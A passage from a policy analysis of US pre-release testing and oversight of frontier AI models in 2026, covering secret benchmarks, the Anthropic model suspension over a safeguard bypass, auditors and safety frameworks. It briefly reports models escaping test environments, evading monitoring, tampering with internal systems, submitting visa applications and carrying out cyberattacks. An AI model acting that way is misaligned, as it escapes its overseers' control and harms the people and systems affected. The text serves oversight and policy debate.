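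The agencies then set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", for which the order gives no number. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting Cairncross, the science adviser and the director of CISA. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored.

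If the company asks and learns that its model is covered, under the order it can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". In the example, that period would start on 2 August, so the government could have the model 60 days before the public does. Press reports often wrongly describe the period as the 30 days before public release.

The company and the government also choose together which trusted partners get early access. A bank or power company can then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have an equally capable one. The order calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, so that organisations don't duplicate each other's searches and the weaknesses they find get fixed.

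Section 3 states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The company could skip every step and release its model on 1 September without breaking the order.

Thirty days is enough for some tests and too short for others. GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days to solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, so testers could repeat such a run many times. But Active Site's laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft of the order called for 90 days, which would have left time for some longer studies.

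### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic. The company had just released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
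|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shuts both models down for everyone |
| 26 June | About 100 American organisations regain access to Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

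The department's order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by suspending access for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The NSA, which the executive order had just assigned to judge such models, was using Mythos and was also affected, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

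The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which they had used to make the model identify flaws in software. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could give users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws.

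Anthropic tested its claim by giving the same task to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. This is the right comparison for judging uplift, but Anthropic ran the tests itself while its best product was off the market. The flaws were also easy ones, so the results provide little evidence about whether the same bypass would have worked on hard flaws, where Fable 5's ability would have mattered more.

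Better information from government testers might have settled the question. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that its results had little influence. The decision came instead from a struggle among presidential advisers, officials and business leaders. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public heard this judgement from Anthropic rather than CAISI because officials had by then told CAISI to pause its reports.

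The benchmark in the executive order would not have settled the dispute either. It measures what a model can do, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same by that measure, but the two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked. They also had no shared standard for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

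To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to the reported technique, not to unreported ones. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

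The legal basis for the suspension is uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the department relied on export regulations, which usually stop companies from sending goods such as advanced chips abroad. They also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by writing to a company, but it had never done so to control access to an AI model. A customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't receive a copy of it, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to this kind of remote access, which suggests its supporters doubted whether existing law was enough.

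### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said the agencies had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials discussed it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says it was unclear after that meeting whether the text was final.

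On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. He had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the framework does not seem to have stopped all sharing with Britain.

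In July, before the framework was complete, Google said it had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6. The framework may therefore have formalised what the largest companies were already doing. If so, it will matter more for smaller developers, who have no such relationship with the government.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

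At the end of September 2026, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and announced an accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* describes it as a voluntary safety pact. Trump calls it "morally binding", but courts are unlikely to enforce it.

He announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office that year.

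The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes three pieces of work. Clayton and Cairncross run a group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

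The task force could change what the government looks for in a model, though not who tests it before release. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The science advisers' report covers biological risks and loss of control, which the cyber benchmark leaves out. The reporting system would add evidence from real use, including failures that testers did not think to look for. The task force's first case was of this kind and concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

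Such a system works only if companies report embarrassing failures. The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but it is unclear what they would do about either without new rules. After the events of June, a company may also hesitate to report a jailbreak if it thinks the government might suspend its model in response.

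### Should the tests be secret?

Some secrecy about the tests is easy to defend. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a published benchmark could help adversaries learn which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and companies are more willing to give the government a model without safeguards if they trust it to keep the model confidential.

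Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Princeton University researchers found errors in a public benchmark's answer key because they could read it, but few people could check the NSA's benchmark that way. Chance alone can also produce a wrong decision. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a model is covered if it succeeds on at least 60. A model with a true success rate of 55% would reach 60 about 18% of the time. If two rival companies each had such a model, the government would treat the models differently in about 30% of cases, and neither company could tell that luck was the reason.

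Companies also find it hard to plan. A small developer has to set a release date, sign contracts and raise money without knowing whether the government will want to see its model first. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) points out that a company can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part. Customers have trouble planning too, and War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable interruptions to American models push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones.

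Hickok mainly objects to the lack of oversight. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, the audit agency that exposed the Pentagon's shortage of testers. It also provides no way to challenge a decision. She contrasts this with drug approval and car safety regulation, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can examine the record. The comparison has limits, because a published drug trial does not help anyone make a more dangerous drug. But it applies well to the testing procedure, which the government could publish while keeping the questions secret.

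Much of the disagreement comes from treating the system as a single secret when it has several parts.

| Part of the system | Main reason for secrecy | Main cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Attackers could study them and models could train on them | Outsiders cannot find errors |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | Companies cannot tell whether to expect a review |
| Results for each model | They could show criminals which model to use | Buyers and researchers cannot learn from them |
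| Rules of procedure | They might reveal what companies have agreed to | Nobody can check whether the government treats companies alike |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks and weakest for the rules, which the government has not classified. Other testers already make this kind of distinction. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation hides its data but plans to publish each model's scores. AISI published its results on Zero Energy without revealing the network. It also disclosed that a configuration mistake had given the models a head start, so readers could adjust their conclusions. If the NSA made the same mistake, a company might face a month's delay without learning why.

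Keeping information secret within the government does not fully protect it either. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create a target for spies and criminals. If the government asks for models without safeguards, it has to guard them at least as well as the companies do.

### Does the voluntary system work as a licence?

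The fullest argument that the government in effect licenses frontier models is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of Trump. It contends that no single step creates a licensing regime but that the steps together do, because the government sets a standard, influences who gets a model early and, in practice, decides when the public may have it.

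The events of June and July suggest that a voluntary government request can work much like a licence requirement. For 18 days, the Commerce Department formally required a licence for the two models, which it named in a letter quoted by Harvard Law Review. If Sacks's account is right, the letter came after Anthropic refused a voluntary request. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios later reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

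The pressure also began before the executive order. Claims Journal (2026) reported in early May that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to an earlier version of Mythos.

There are also good reasons for doubt. The government acted against Anthropic over a weakness that someone reported after Fable 5's launch, not for refusing to be tested. By Anthropic's account, it had worked with the government on testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. The framework did not exist yet, and the department used a power from export law that would remain if Trump withdrew the executive order. OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days, and the company may have judged that a short preview was sensible for a model with strong hacking skills. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

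The framework does not require a licence, but the government has shown that it can impose one on a particular company within hours, so its requests carry more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The threat of a licence requirement probably matters most to companies with the most to lose. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The threat has little effect on a Chinese developer whose model people have already downloaded.

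The arrangement is harsher than an ordinary licence in one respect, because a company applying for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal a refusal. Anthropic got a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon that gave no reason that it could answer. This helps explain why the company has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would give officials more formal power over Anthropic, but it could also require them to explain how they use that power.

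A clearer test of the claim would be how the government responds if a company releases a covered model without offering it for review. If the government did nothing, the system would look voluntary after all. No such release appears to have been reported, but outsiders might not notice one because the government does not publish a list of covered models.

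## Who should do the testing?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. An outside auditor is one of four possible testers. The others are the developer itself, a government body such as CAISSI, and an industry organisation that companies set up to write rules for its members and check that members follow them.

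The tester needs access to the model, often without its safeguards, and the expertise to bring out its full capabilities. The tester must also be independent enough to report unfavorable results, and must keep secrets, finish before the release date and be accountable to someone for mistakes.

| | Developer | Government body | Independent auditor | Industry organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete, from the start of training | What companies agree to or the law requires | What the contract allows | What members agree to |
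| Expertise | Best on its own models, weaker on weapons | Best on weapons and espionage, short of AI specialists | Varies, and often comes from former company staff | Mostly borrowed from members |
| Independence | Very little | From companies, but not from politicians | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Weak if members control the board |
| Secrets | Guards its own but rarely sees the state's | Can hold both kinds, which makes it a target for spies | Needs secure premises, and clearances for some tests | Has to keep one member's secrets from another |
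| Speed | Fastest | Depends on staff numbers | Fast if it starts well before release | Slow while members negotiate the rules |
| Accountability | To shareholders, and to courts after harm | To elected politicians, unless results stay secret | To its client, unless the law sets its duties | To its members, unless a regulator supervises it |

Developers will do most of the testing under any arrangement, because they have the model months before anyone else. But a bad result can stop a product launch. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that moving resources into safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on capability.

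A government body has no product to sell, but it can come under political pressure, as CAISI did when officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports. In August, Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) published a letter in which senators asked the administration to work with Congress to put the testing rules into law, so that companies and their customers would know them in advance.

### Research centres as assessors

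The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA both helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it, and that nobody outside the process can catch its errors.

Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for a government sponsor. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way through its FedRAMP programme. An outside assessor examines the provider's security, and an agency then decides whether to accept the risk.

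Liu also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model before the public. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. The government has published no criteria, so a regional power company cannot currently find out whether it qualifies.

The research centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the same agencies, and they have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. This is good evidence that they could do the tests and keep the secrets, but weaker evidence that they would correct the NSA. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would appoint the centres and already pays them. Someone outside the Pentagon, such as GAO, should therefore review a sample of their assessments.

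### Levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarizes his view that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

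*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with co-authors at dozens of organisations, defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, a tester might find out whether a model can break into a network. An auditor would also check that the company ran the tests it reported, that it ran them on the version it released, and that the monitoring it described is switched on.

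The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system, in which an auditor might spend three weeks with one model and take the company's records on trust. AAL-4 is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. It would require an independent way to confirm that nobody had altered the records or left a model out of them. The levels are useful because a company could otherwise call itself "audited" after either exercise.

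The main argument for deep access is that a company can't publish everything an outsider would need to judge its claims, since some of it is legitimately confidential. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this, because METR learned from unpublished examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The highest level has less support and still seems to be a goal for auditors rather than a service that a developer could buy.

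Access also does little good if auditors are afraid to use it. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and under the task force's deadline companies hire their own auditors, so they can choose lenient ones unless further rules prevent it. A public body could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a fee on developers. The contract should also let a company block publication only to protect a genuine secret, and someone other than the company should decide what counts as one.

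The Decoder describes how insurers and business customers could also put pressure on developers by demanding audits before doing business with them. An insurer that has to pay for failures would want a strict auditor. This could work well for leaked data or broken software, but no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so insurers would have less reason to pay for tests aimed at them.

### An industry body

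Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (AFP, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed the work. SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

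*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight. They have since decided to go ahead without it and hope to launch the authority by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that story, reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public.

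SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier safety promises, and accredit auditors. Its organisers have not decided whether it would also run tests. Some doubt that the government's centre has the resources to do all the testing frontier models need.

The plan's main weakness, compared with FINRA, is that a company could leave SAFA if it disliked a decision. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that self-regulation under the September accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly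 objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

An industry body can also give its insiders too much influence. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear SAFA will keep such competitors from helping to write the standards. The organisers' list of possible scientific advisers includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although they have not approached everyone on it. If she became an adviser, SAFA could accredit an auditor that its own adviser founded.

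The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) treats an industry body as likely and proposes ways to make it trustworthy. In it, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, lists five problems for the White House task force to solve: who sets the safety standards, how the body can win the trust of the public and allies, how to respond to serious incidents, how to keep open models safe, and how to compete with China.

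Nguyen expects that companies deciding on their own would measure only whether AI can improve itself, its capabilities in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Security officials might also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups might want to know whether it leaks personal details. Nguyen therefore wants a national laboratory or federally funded research centre to help choose what to measure, and a technology policy group to represent the public.

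He would also open the industry body to hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on the standards and, if the companies ignored them, could complain publicly or appeal to a government overseer. Allied testers such as AISI would also have a way to comment.

Nguyen's evidence is FINRA's reputation, which he credits to its thousands of members and the public representatives on its board. The comparison is weaker for a body with six core members, because each company would have a large say in the rules that bind it. Outsiders who can only advise and complain would also have less power than FINRA's public directors, who can vote. The government overseer is therefore the most important part of his plan.

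### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

On 13 October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House to strengthen public testing. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds is the Republican chairman of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee summarises the letter in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

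The senators want NIST and CAISSI to write standards for advanced AI faster, with enough money and technical staff to keep up with new models. They want CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified private testers would add to this work as partners. The senators also call for auditing and for AI that helps defenders.

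As their main evidence, they write that companies and researchers are examining "tens of thousands" of cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, got around safeguards, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things. That number is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show how many of the cases were serious or whether outside testers would have prevented them.

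Cantwell's own plan, published six days earlier, is tougher. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that it calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies had asked Senate leaders for much the same in a September letter, arguing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Three bills in Congress would combine a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a formal system of evaluations. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office.

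### What the tests would cost

For some tests, most of the money goes on skilled people rather than computing. A model can solve AISI's Zero Energy network for a few hundred dollars of computing, but AISI spent five months building it. Using one good test on many models spreads the cost of building it, which favours a common tester over a separate auditor at each company who has to build new tests.

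Raising CAISI's 2026 budget to the level of Britain's institute would cost roughly $75 million more a year. For comparison, Public Knowledge (2025) and its allies asked Congress to grant NIST an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. These are modest sums for a government, though Congress would have to keep paying them.

A private audit team of 20 people would cost $8 million a year if each person cost $400,000, including overheads. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to the figures Martin cites, but 40% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 million. This is a good reason to limit the most demanding audits to the largest developers. AVERI's $7.5 million in donations would not pay for one such team for a year, although it is enough to study how audits should work.

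Liu acknowledges that outside assessors would add time and expense to the federal process, but calls this manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. That seems right for the buildings, but staff may be harder to find because they cannot assess AI models and do their existing work at the same time.

SAFA's members could easily afford its running costs, and under Nguyen's plan the public would pay only for the overseer and the research centre. But if members alone fund SAFA, they can threaten to stop paying.

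### What happened at Boeing

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 30 June 2026, a witness told Senator Cantwell that letting AI companies certify themselves was inadequate given the scale of the danger. Cantwell replied that "it certainly hasn't worked out in aviation" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Aviation is a useful precedent because it had an outside check, which still failed.

An American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX through this process in March 2017.

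The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised how far the software could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

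The FAA had the legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it based its decision on an outdated description. A frontier model can also change between testing and release, so an auditor who examines an early version needs to know what the company changed afterwards. Auditors also need to inspect systems and records themselves, because a company's summary may leave out a crucial fact.

Outside checks can still be useful despite Boeing's case. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, though pilot training, better equipment and independent crash investigations also contributed. After the MAX disasters, the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software. Congress still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but it gave the agency more control over them and required manufacturers to disclose more about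 safety-critical systems.

When an AI model behaves badly inside a company, outsiders may never hear of it, so they cannot count on accidents to reveal what the tests missed. In aviation, by contrast, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators recover flight recorders from the wreckage.

### Can anyone outside the laboratories do it?

The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, and AI companies can make the same argument. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concedes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do.

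Outsiders have nevertheless found problems that the developers missed. Researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Neither discovery required the ability to build a frontier model. Checking a claim is often easier than building the system behind it, if the checker can see the evidence.

Some tests also need knowledge that AI companies are unlikely to have. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Senator Cantwell argues that federal agencies should lead because the government employs specialists in cybersecurity, biological defence and nuclear security.

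The objection is strongest when outsiders need long experience with a particular model, or when the evidence consists of a company's daily work. For example, measuring how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic requires relying heavily on Anthropic's staff and records. Government expertise is also uneven. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was absent from the task force at its launch, even though its job is to protect civilian networks.

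Many of the people who could ease the shortage of testers used to work for the AI companies, as Brundage did, so barring them would make it worse. The White House's removal of a CAISI director, partly because he came from Anthropic, will not encourage others to apply. Requiring testers to sell their shares and avoid testing their former employer's models for a year or two would address the conflict of interest while excluding fewer people.

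A small team can also check a large set of results by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a developer reports 100 test results and an outside team has time to repeat 10. If 20 of the results are wrong, the team has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of the bad ones. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 19%. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a careless or dishonest developer, but it can easily miss a single important error. The outside team should always repeat the tests for the worst dangers, with government specialists where the work involves weapons, and sample the rest.

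## How do test results lead to decisions?

No matter who tests a model, someone has to decide how to act on the results. Frontier model developers try to make part of that decision in advance by writing down which results they would consider dangerous and how they would respond.

Suppose a developer worries that criminals could use its new model to cut off a town's electricity. Before it finishes training the model, it sets a threshold: if the model takes over the control computer in more than 10% of runs on a simulated network, the developer will not release it to the public without a safeguard. The model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, so the developer builds a filter to block requests for this kind of attack. A red team then tries to get past the filter on the exact version the company plans to release. If the filter withstands these attempts, senior managers decide who gets the model and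 when. After release, the developer watches for people trying to evade the filter and repairs it if someone succeeds.

The developer, like the city buying a call summariser, sets its threshold before the test so that it can't explain away a bad result. The threshold should also leave a margin, since models can improve between tests. Anthropic's early safety policy called for tests that would allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence, so it had relied on rough estimates. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, though the company thought it unlikely that those tests had badly understated what its models could do.

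Checking a safeguard is also hard, because the red team may be less skilled than the attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one attempt to measure a red team's skill. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its biological weapons filters. It compared an automated system that does the same work with the people who had searched in those bounties between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had at least matched all of them combined. This is good evidence that the system is a strong attacker, but it does not show how many weaknesses both the system and the people missed.

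Monitoring can lead a company to revise a risk assessment. Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings in August 2026, citing recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

### How OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out the company's thresholds and what it will do when a model crosses one. The frameworks differ most in how binding their thresholds are.

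OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" as enough to open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

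| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for months | AI helps to double the pace of progress, or a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost |
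| What crossing it triggers | High: stronger security against theft. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Plans for closer monitoring of AI development, security research and alignment assessments, with progress described in public reports |
| Promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate | Yes, with an exception if a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards | No |

To use its exception, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

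OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under that standard, OpenAI had to act without first proving that the model was dangerous. The framework offered less guidance on what to do next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from 2025, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds.

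OpenAI's framework has no threshold for persuasion. The company moved persuasion to its other policies in 2025, so a chatbot more persuasive than any human debater would not trigger the framework's rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

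These statements are compatible because the policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of AI progress in one year and lets Anthropic "observe or expect" it. AI must also account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress. Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark results lag behind the research that improves them. But it also makes the decision hard to check, and Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when.

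Experts can disagree when a measurement falls near a threshold. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress up to July had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of two. METR thought the models might already have crossed it, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Under a strict rule, that small difference would have decided whether Anthropic had to act.

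### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level needed. The policy once required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

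Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If one careful company stops development, the leading models may come from companies that take fewer precautions.

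The evidence had also become harder to judge with a yes-or-no rule. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. When such a judgement can stop a company's main work, the people making it are under a lot of pressure.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic also issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it writes the thresholds it has to meet.

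Anthropic later made clear that it could still pause, and in November it partly did. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

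The November pause weakens the claim that a company will never slow down alone. But the pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Other companies and governments can't plan around a pause that depends on one company's judgement at the time.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

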